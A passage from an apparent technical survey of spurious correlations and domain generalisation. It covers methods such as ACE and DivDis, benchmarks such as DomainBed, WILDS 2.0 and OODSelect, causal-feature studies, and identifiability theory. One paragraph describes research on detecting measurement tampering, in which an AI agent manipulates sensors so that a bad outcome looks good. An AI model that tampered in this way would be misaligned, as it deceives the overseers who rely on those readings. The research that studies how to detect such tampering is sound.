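Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to remove the dependence on one ideal mix. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs only a lower bound on the share of unlabelled images where the cues conflict. With two heads, each training step works as follows.

1. For every unlabelled image, compute the probability that the first head predicts "waterbird" and the second "landbird", and the probability of the reverse.
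2. For each of these two combinations, select the images with the highest probability. The lower bound determines how many.
3. Train the heads to make those conflicting predictions more confidently, and apply no penalty to the remaining images.

The bound starts at zero and rises during training. If it reaches 20% in the example with 100 pictures, ACE selects ten pictures for each combination. The bird and background heads already disagree on 15 of each, so they incur almost no penalty if both are confident. If the bound reaches 50%, ACE selects 25 for each combination, and 20 of the 50 selections force the heads to disagree where the bird and background match.

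Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible penalty whenever the bound does not exceed the true share for either combination. With balanced classes, the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty under DivDis only if the share is exactly 50%, and under D-BAT only if it is 100%. A penalty that meets this condition does not favour any other pair over the correct one, but this does not guarantee that training will find the correct pair. Ordinary training, which has no penalty on unlabelled images, also meets the condition.

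The experiments used six datasets in which the cues never conflicted in the labelled training images, and varied the share of unlabelled images with conflicting cues from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best when the share was 10%, and its accuracy fell as the share rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at shares of 50% and above but poorly below that. ACE therefore tolerates a wider range of shares than the older methods, but developers still need a rough idea of the share. The scoring used test labels to match each head to a cue, so the scores measure whether the heads found both cues, not whether developers would choose the right head.

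ACE can also use training data that contain exceptions. The table gives results on the original Waterbirds dataset. "Background accuracy" measures how well one of the heads recognises the scene.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
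| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound separated the two cues more cleanly than DivDis. Its worst-group accuracy was three points higher, a small lead given that DivDis's had a standard deviation of eight points across runs. With the lower bound, ACE's worst-group accuracy was barely better than ordinary training's.

Daniels and colleagues propose setting the bound without target labels by trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not sharply raise the loss on held-out data. The loss was a very good guide on synthetic images and a moderately good one on real photographs. However, they chose the cut-off for a sharp rise using the true share and the test results.

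Daniels and colleagues used the same type of image network for all the photographic datasets, so their results with ACE do not resolve the criticism about pretrained models. They also acknowledge that ACE's heads, like D-BAT's models, may disagree because of an unrelated feature.

### Finding conflicting images and labelling them correctly

None of these methods can separate two cues that always agree in both the labelled and the unlabelled data. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), which trains models with different preferences for shape and texture, also assumes that the spurious correlation does not hold in the unlabelled data.

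Finding suitable unlabelled images may require the style labels that developers hoped to avoid. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest drain, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. The unlabelled set contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain, so someone had to know which X-rays showed one. For patients without a drain, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

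The few target labels also have to be right. If annotators mislabel 10% of the conflicting pictures at random, choosing a head using a single label gives the background head 10% of the time, but using the majority of five labels does so 0.9% of the time. More labels do not help if the background causes the mistakes, for instance if annotators take any distant bird over water for a gull.

Knowledge about how the cues conflict can sometimes replace these labels. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent manipulates sensors to make a bad outcome look good. A classifier trained on trustworthy readings could learn to predict either good outcomes or good readings. In these tests the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the outcome must be bad when the heads disagree, and the head that predicts a bad outcome is the one to keep.

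In a test of detecting whether a diamond was still in its vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method. That method also did best on a second dataset. Unlike ACE, however, it relies on sensors contradicting each other, and a more capable agent might avoid such contradictions.

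## The case for ordinary training, and whether benchmarks test it fairly

All the methods described so far need something extra, such as domain labels, edited copies, style labels or unlabelled images on which the cues disagree. Supporters of ordinary training argue that developers should put the same effort into more varied data, larger networks and careful tuning. The success of last-layer retraining gives them some support, because it implies that ordinary training had already learned usable features of the content. Their main evidence is large comparisons in which special methods brought little or no gain.

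### DomainBed and WILDS 2.0

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observed that researchers had tested domain generalisation methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. The paper introduced DomainBed, software that runs nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets under the same conditions. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Another, Terra Incognita, contains pictures from wildlife cameras in four places.

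Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy in the held-out domains for six of the methods. "Source" means they chose the settings using spare images from the training domains, and "oracle" means they used labels from the test domain.

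| Method | All seven datasets, source | All seven datasets, oracle | Colored MNIST, source | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

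In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no method beat ordinary training's overall average by more than one percentage point, however they chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and accept that rival methods might gain from the same improvements.

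The "ordinary" training included augmentation, which on the photographic datasets randomly changed the colours of training images and turned some of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so this training depends partly on someone's decision about which features a classifier can do without.

A second benchmark, WILDS 2.0, tests whether unlabelled data help under shifts that occur in practice. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from the original WILDS. They tested the alignment methods DANN and CORAL, along with self-training methods such as Noisy Student, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. They also tested self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled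 data through an artificial task, such as filling in missing words. The table gives results outside the training domains for six of the datasets.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | DANN | CORAL | Noisy Student | Self-supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in a new hospital; accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Land use in later years; accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
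| Animals on new cameras; F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth in new countries; correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Activity of new molecules; average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 | 27.5 | not run |
| Reviews; accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | not run | 53.9% |

Only the first two datasets, both for image classification, showed clear gains. The alignment methods did not beat ordinary training on any dataset in the table. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because every method except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches, though that success evidently did not carry over to the hospital and satellite data.

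Augmentation alone raised ordinary training's accuracy on tumours from 70.8% to 82.0%. It included colour changes that imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, so it relied partly on knowledge of the style variable. When Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added the true labels of the "unlabelled" images to ordinary training, accuracy on land use rose from 34.8% to 58.7%, far higher than any method achieved without them.

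The networks used in both benchmarks are now outdated, but the benchmarks still matter because they set the standard that a specialised method has to beat a well-tuned ordinary model under equal conditions.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) suggests why ordinary training does so well. It reports that models with higher accuracy in the source domain usually have higher accuracy in other domains too. The pattern held across many models and several kinds of shift, including those in satellite images, wildlife camera photos and new versions of standard image collections.

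Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the condition as follows. For every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of f)| ≤ ε,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that the points for different models lie close to a straight line. If a is 2 and ε is zero, models with source accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% have target accuracies of about 66%, 74% and 79%. The shift costs every model some accuracy but leaves their order unchanged.

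A developer in this position could choose the model that does best on source data. Many researchers also took the positive relationship between source and target accuracy as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A shortcut that fails in the target domain raises source accuracy and lowers target accuracy, so if models differed mainly in how much they relied on such shortcuts, target accuracy would fall as source accuracy rose.

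### Causal features on tabular data

Researchers can't easily tell which features of an image are causes. In a table, each column has a name, so they can choose the causes by hand and train only on those. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They sorted each task's features using published research and medical advice. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may influence them too. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal because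 diabetes raises the risk of it.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, up to the margin of error. Models that used only the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the strictly causal ones came last. Using every feature also didn't make accuracy fall further in a new domain than using only causal ones, except in predicting hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy fell less because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

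This result is partly due to how little information the strict selection kept. For hospital mortality, it kept five of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features did little more than predict the majority class. The wider selection is therefore a fairer test of the causal approach, and models trained on it performed much closer to those trained on the full set.

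In theory, a predictor based on all the causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change without limit. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted this. Real changes may be too mild for the guarantee to matter, and a dataset may omit some of the causes. They also suggest why ordinary training does well: if every domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. That follows only if, in addition, the weights depend only on the features or the features determine the class. The domains of Colored MNIST, for example, contain the same combinations of digit, colour and label in different proportions, but the best way to use colour in one domain is the worst in another.

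### Stable features that are not causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal were often not stable. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, many of these features were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, including place of birth and race in the income task. For many features outside both sets, that relation changed little or not at all. A model with all the features could rely on the stable ones, whatever their causal status.

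They also give a small synthetic example in which the outcome is

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r represents the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training but may change at test time. Let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. With plenty of data, a model that uses both features learns to predict x + r, and its expected squared error at test time is (1 − s)² + 1. A model that uses only x has an error of s² + 1.

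| Value of s at test time | Both features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model with both features wins until the unstable relation has lost half its strength. (Since r helps to produce y in this equation, calling it non-causal is debatable, but the arithmetic depends only on whether its effect is stable.)

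In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues defend the principle that stable features generalise, but they give up the idea that knowledge of causes is enough to find them. They detected the unstable features by comparing how the outcome depended on them in different domains, which requires outcomes from those domains. A developer preparing for a new hospital or country has none from there. Checking stability across several training domains would help. Invariant causal prediction takes this approach, but it selected any features in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

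Hidden common causes may explain why dropping non-causal features can make predictions less stable. Suppose 80% of graduates have a high income in rich districts and 50% in poor ones. If 75% of graduates live in rich districts in the source region and 25% in the target region, the share of graduates with a high income falls from 72.5% to 57.5%. A model that uses only education cannot account for this change. House prices may not cause anyone's income, but a model that also uses them can distinguish rich districts from poor ones and predict the correct rates of 80% and 50% in both regions.

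Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *When Shifts Happen*. They show that adding features of this kind makes the inputs more informative about the outcome within each domain and reduces how much the remaining relation varies between domains. In one of their comparisons, boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. A simple neural network did slightly worse with all features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%). Most of the benefit came from restoring plausible causes that the strictly causal set had left out.

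### Which shifts reveal a shortcut

Ordinary training can win on a benchmark either because the model does not rely on a shortcut or because the shortcut still works on the test data. An example with invented numbers for Waterbirds shows how easily the second can happen. Network A uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background. Network B uses both the bird and the background, and is right 98% of the time when they match and 58% when they do not. B therefore has higher overall accuracy than A if the bird and background match in more than 80% of the test images.

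| Share of pictures with a matching background | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (source domain) | 90% | 96% |
| 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% |

A benchmark in which 85% of the test pictures match contains a shift in the spurious correlation, and B loses four points because of it. But B, which relies on the background, still ranks first. The ranking reverses only when the share of matching pictures falls below 80%.

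Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains informally that the spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal become sufficiently weak, outside the training domain. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets still show it. They call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better ones.

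The DomainBed results fit this criticism. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that, except in Colored MNIST, changing the domain alters the images but probably not how they relate to the class. Colored MNIST was the only dataset whose designers reversed the cue, and the only one where a special method clearly helped. With oracle selection, which uses test labels to choose the settings, IRM beat ordinary training by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST and trailed it by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets. Without test labels, IRM gained nothing on Colored MNIST either.

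Averages hide much of this. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy for each of the three Colored MNIST domains. Ordinary training scored 67.8% and 69.1% on the first two and 21.1% on the third, where the colour cue is reversed. The paper's method scored 59.9% on that third domain, a gain of 38.8 points. The gain falls to 12.7 points when averaged over the three domains, and to 1.8 when averaged over seven datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of work by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, recommends avoiding such averages and preferring benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line.

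Defenders of ordinary training can reasonably reply that if most real shifts are mild, a benchmark with mild shifts is realistic, and network B is the better choice for the 85% case. Choosing only benchmarks where the source ranking fails would bias the comparison towards special methods. It is therefore fair to call a benchmark "misspecified" if it is presented as a test of robustness to shortcuts, but not if it is used to predict which model will do best on average in the next hospital.

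A missing or negative correlation between source and target accuracy does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Failures inside the average

The line may hold for a test set as a whole but fail for a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method to look for such parts.

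1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and record each one's source accuracy.
2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

In practice, the search gives each target example a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

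correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ (S − sum of weights)²,

where S is the chosen size. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Target data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
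| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays, but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Patients in the subset were more likely to have a condition labelled "Pleural Other" (68%, compared with 61% overall), while the share of X-rays without any finding was almost the same. Among the wildlife camera images, those outside the subset resembled the training data, with bobcats centred and in daylight. Those inside it included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

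A model can do worse than another on three quarters of the X-rays and still do better overall. If it is 10 points more accurate on 23% of the X-rays and one point less accurate on the other 77%, its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points higher. The example also shows a limit of the evidence, because a strongly negative correlation can occur even when the loss of accuracy is very small.

A search over so many examples might find a pattern by chance, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, when the search and the check used different families of network. Wrong labels in the test set do not seem to explain the negative correlation. They could produce one, because a model that recognises the true class scores lower on a mislabelled picture, but then the examples that models most often get wrong should also show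 it, and their correlation was close to zero.

These checks make it likely that the subsets reflect something systematic in how the models fail, but they don't identify the cue. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what set the subsets apart, the answers for the wildlife pictures included "frost" and "motion blur", but the results were inconsistent. For tissue slides, they think the cue may not be something a person could name.

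They also discuss the objection that a correlation is not spurious if it improves predictions overall. They answer that the people in the affected part of the data still receive worse predictions. This is the reasoning behind worst-group accuracy, applied to groups that nobody had defined in advance.

### Broad pretraining and captions

The datasets above mostly test networks trained for a single task. Many current systems instead start from a model trained on a vast collection of captioned images, and its developers never had to decide which properties were content.

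Captions can separate content from style because they describe more than one property. The best-known scheme, which the model CLIP uses, is contrastive learning with each picture's caption in place of an edited copy. If s_ij is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

−log [exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)].

Suppose a batch contains a duck on a lake, a duck in a forest, a pigeon by a lake and a pigeon in a forest, each with a caption naming the bird and the scene. A network that records only the scene must give both forest captions the same score for a forest picture, so its loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69. The same limit applies to a network that records only the bird. Only a network that records both can bring the loss close to zero. If the pictures had class labels instead of captions, and every duck were on a lake and every pigeon in a forest, recording the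 scene alone would be enough.

The user can then classify new pictures without further training by comparing them with the phrases "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". These phrases specify which property matters. In this sense, captions serve as content labels, although people wrote them for other reasons.

How well this separation works depends on the captions. If a caption says only "duck", the scene remains useful evidence for the word, because most photographs of ducks show water. Few captions mention the make of a scanner or the compression of a file. The data also has to include cases that break the correlation. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the typical level when the new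 domain kept the usual correlation between colour and label, but most of the gap closed when the new domain reversed it.

Pretraining has clearly raised benchmark scores, which makes them harder to interpret. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that recent methods combine features from models trained on web data with features learned from the source domains, and that results have improved dramatically. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better methods rather than stronger pretraining.

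Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, on the subsets that OODSelect had found, without training the models on the source data. Models with higher source accuracy were also more accurate on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tissue images. The researchers warn against reading this as evidence of robustness, because the subsets contain images that were difficult for models trained on one particular source domain, and that domain has no special status for a model trained on the web. The web data may also have included the test images.

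Evidence from text suggests that broad pretraining alone does not remove shortcuts. The classifiers that relied on negation words in MultiNLI and the reward models with length biases all started from broadly pretrained language models, but the narrower sets of labels added after pretraining introduced their own correlations.

The most recent models make few mistakes on simple questions, but they make them unevenly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs or naming colours in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four versions that differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a single try and the chance of getting a whole family right four times in a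 row, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Single try | Whole family, four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The stricter score is somewhat like worst-group accuracy because it separates models with similar averages. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, 16 correct answers in a row would occur only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's stricter score is 92.4%, which means that its errors cluster on particular questions. Different models also tend to fail on the same version of a task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version, while the other three versions caused few mistakes.

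A misleading cue would produce this pattern, but the exam does not isolate spurious cues, because the versions of a task can differ in several ways at once, including in their correct answers. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Another 8% fall into the category closest to a shortcut, in which a model gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle although the wording had changed, or accepted a false premise. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy ones would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

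A direct test would keep the object and the correct answer the same and change only one cue that usually accompanies them, such as the water behind a duck. It would also need new pictures, since a model trained on the web may already have seen existing ones with their labels.

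## Whether the content can be identified without labels for it

Benchmark scores measure a method's accuracy, but not whether its training data determined which properties were content. If two different sets of properties fit the data equally well as the content, no algorithm can identify the correct set from the data alone, however many examples it gets. The choice then has to depend on something else, such as domain labels, an assumption about the causes, or a bias in how networks learn.

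### Two explanations of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which each data point has a class, a digit and a colour, all with two possible values. The data points come from two equally large domains, but nobody recorded which point came from which.

| What matches the class | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% |
| Digit only | 11.25% |
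| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Suppose that in examples pooled from two domains, the digit matches the class 75% of the time, colour matches it 85% of the time, and both match it 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the time. These figures fit if the digit is the content and determines the class with 25% noise, while colour matches the class 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. They fit equally well if colour is the content and determines the class with 15% noise, while the digit matches the class 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other.

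An algorithm therefore learns the same classifier in both cases. Suppose it relies on the digit, and the spurious cue later matches the class only 10% of the time. The classifier is then right 75% of the time if the digit was the content and 10% of the time if colour was the content. More pooled data would only make the estimates of the four percentages more precise. Domain labels resolve the ambiguity because they show which cue has the same accuracy in both domains.

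Lin and colleagues tested this with images. They used Colored MNIST, where the content is the digit, and built a counterpart, MCOLOR, where the content is the colour. The table shows accuracy after the spurious cue has reversed.

| Method | Domain labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
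| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL, which builds artificial domains from a first model's behaviour, relied on the digit in both datasets. Its success on Colored MNIST came from a bias that happened to suit that dataset.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of the result, counting the direct causes of the class as the invariant features. Whenever spurious features are related to the class, a different process, in which some of those spurious features are invariant, could have produced the same inputs and labels. The theorem does not show that this alternative process is plausible, so knowledge of how the data were collected can still rule it out.

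Even a feature that predicts every training label is not necessarily the content. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label of every correctly labelled picture, but the same data could have arisen if someone had labelled the scenes, made mistakes in 5% of them, and then pasted in a bird to match each recorded label. In that case, the scene would be the content and the bird would be a spurious cue.

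Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measure how much this kind of ambiguity limits accuracy. They assume that one unknown rule assigns classes in both domains, and start with a probability for each possible rule. They then eliminate the rules that contradict the source labels. The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy of the target labels under the remaining rules. If a bird rule and a background rule remain, are equally probable and disagree on 30% of target pictures, the uncertainty is 0.3 bits per picture, and every learner has an expected error of at least 15%. If the bird rule had a probability of 90%, the lowest expected error would be 3%. But the starting probabilities have to come from outside the data.

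### Why unlabelled inputs do not separate the variables

Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying variable, such as an object's size or the colour of the light. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that unlabelled inputs are not enough for this unless the method and the data meet further assumptions.

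A simple case shows why. Let content c and style s be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A program that draws pictures from c and s could instead start from u and v, recover c and s from them, and draw the same pictures. We therefore can't tell from the pictures which pair is the real one, and a representation that separates c from s mixes u and v.

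The mistake makes classification less accurate. If the class is the sign of c, a classifier that uses the sign of u is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy falls to about 52% if the average of s rises from 0 to 3 in a new domain.

In this example, class labels would favour c, which predicts the class perfectly. The theorem by Lin and colleagues, however, applies even when every example has a class label. The disentanglement theorem covers only models with independent variables, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result is likely for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, so a particular method may still find the right variables in practice.

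### Side information instead of domain labels

Lin and colleagues also ask what could replace domain labels. Their method, ZIN, searches for artificial domains as EIIL does and applies the condition of IRM to them, but it may divide the examples only by a variable Z recorded with each one, such as the time or place of a photograph. For choosing among a given set of features, they prove that success depends on two conditions:

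- given the content, no division based on Z helps to predict the class;
- for every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the class.

EIIL breaks the first condition because it can use an example's input and label to choose the example's domain. If it put each class in a separate domain, for instance, even the content would look unstable.

In one test, models had to recognise smiling in celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious cue. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as age and glasses. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven, it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which may depend on whether a person is smiling and so break the first condition.

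ZIN may be less accurate when Z predicts the class directly. In a test on satellite data, models trained on other regions had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate because climate helps to predict land cover.

### From varied domains to a block of content

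With domain labels and enough variation between domains, it is possible to recover content that nobody has labelled. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for a model in which an unknown function g generates the inputs:

x = g(c, s).

They define content c as the hidden variables whose distribution is the same in every domain, and style s as those whose distribution changes. This is narrower than defining content by a stable relation to the class. For example, a disease more common in one hospital than in another would not count as content.

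The result for content assumes the following:

- g is smooth and invertible, so each input reveals c and s completely;
- the hidden variables have smooth distributions, and all their combinations can occur;
- within each domain, the hidden variables are independent of each other;
- if a set of combinations of c and s has positive probability and cannot be described by content alone, at least two domains give it different probabilities.

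The learner fits a model of the same form, with content ĉ and style ŝ, that reproduces the distribution of inputs in every domain. The argument then has four steps.

1. Each input corresponds to one true pair (c, s) and one learned pair (ĉ, ŝ), so ĉ is a function of c and s.
2. The learned content has the same distribution everywhere, so any set of values of ĉ has the same probability in every domain.
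3. If ĉ depended on style, at least one of these sets would correspond to combinations that content alone cannot describe. By the last assumption, two domains would give it different probabilities, which contradicts step 2. So ĉ depends only on c.
4. The map from (c, s) to (ĉ, ŝ) is invertible, and style does not affect ĉ. Since ĉ has as many variables as c, the map from c to ĉ must be invertible too.

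The learned content therefore contains everything in c and nothing from s, but each of its coordinates may mix several coordinates of c. If bill length and leg length both belong to c and have independent standard normal distributions, the calculation with u and v applies to them. Comparing domains cannot separate the two lengths, because neither length's distribution changes between domains. This mixing does not harm classification, since any rule based on c can be rewritten as a rule based on ĉ. Contrastive learning recovers content in the same sense, but it uses matched pairs instead of different domains.

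Style variables change between domains, so Kong and colleagues can recover each one separately, though its scale may be stretched. Recovering n style variables requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different domains. One domain serves as a baseline, and each style variable needs two more because the condition for recovery involves both the slope and the curvature of its log density. Their classifier also uses style, after converting it to a scale shared by all domains.

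*Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) obtains a more precise result by using source labels. Under conditions from nonlinear independent component analysis, its method recovers the hidden variables up to order and scale, then uses the labels to identify which of them are content.

In the example based on Waterbirds, alignment could not distinguish the bird from the scene because the assumption about varied domains fails. "The scene shows water" is not a statement about the bird, yet it had the same probability in both domains. Features of the scene can therefore be mistaken for content.

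In simulations with two content and two style variables, the learned content explained 59% of the variation in the true content with three domains, 74% with five and 85% with nine. The formula requires five domains, but the theory assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. Kong and colleagues used four style variables on PACS, which would require nine domains, but PACS has only four. Their method still reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the next-best method. Most of the improvement came from a term that favours confident predictions on target images, which raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%. Adding the part of the loss that fits the generative model raised it to 93.5%.

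### Dropping the independence assumption

The four steps do not assume that the hidden variables are independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because, for instance, the lighting in a picture may depend on the object. It proves that content can still be recovered as a block if the domains vary enough.

To recover style too, they require small changes in content and small changes in style to move the image in perpendicular directions. In a picture of two pixels, for example, a change in content might brighten both equally, in the direction (1, 1), while a change in style brightens one and darkens the other, in the direction (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular even though each change affects both pixels. If the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the result for content still holds, but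 the learned style may contain traces of content.

A classifier that needs only content therefore does not require the new condition. It still requires the distribution of content to be the same in every domain, which is harder to justify when class frequencies change.

### Separating causes from effects

Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, allow the class frequencies and any of the hidden variables to change. They look for the direct causes of the class, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects, which together contain all the information in the input about the class. Recovering these variables as one block is often not enough, because causes and effects have different roles when conditions change.

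Suppose that 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones have a damaged vessel in every hospital. Among patients with a certain risk factor, 30% are sick in the source hospital and an unknown share p are sick in the target hospital. If 13.5% of these target patients have a damaged vessel, then

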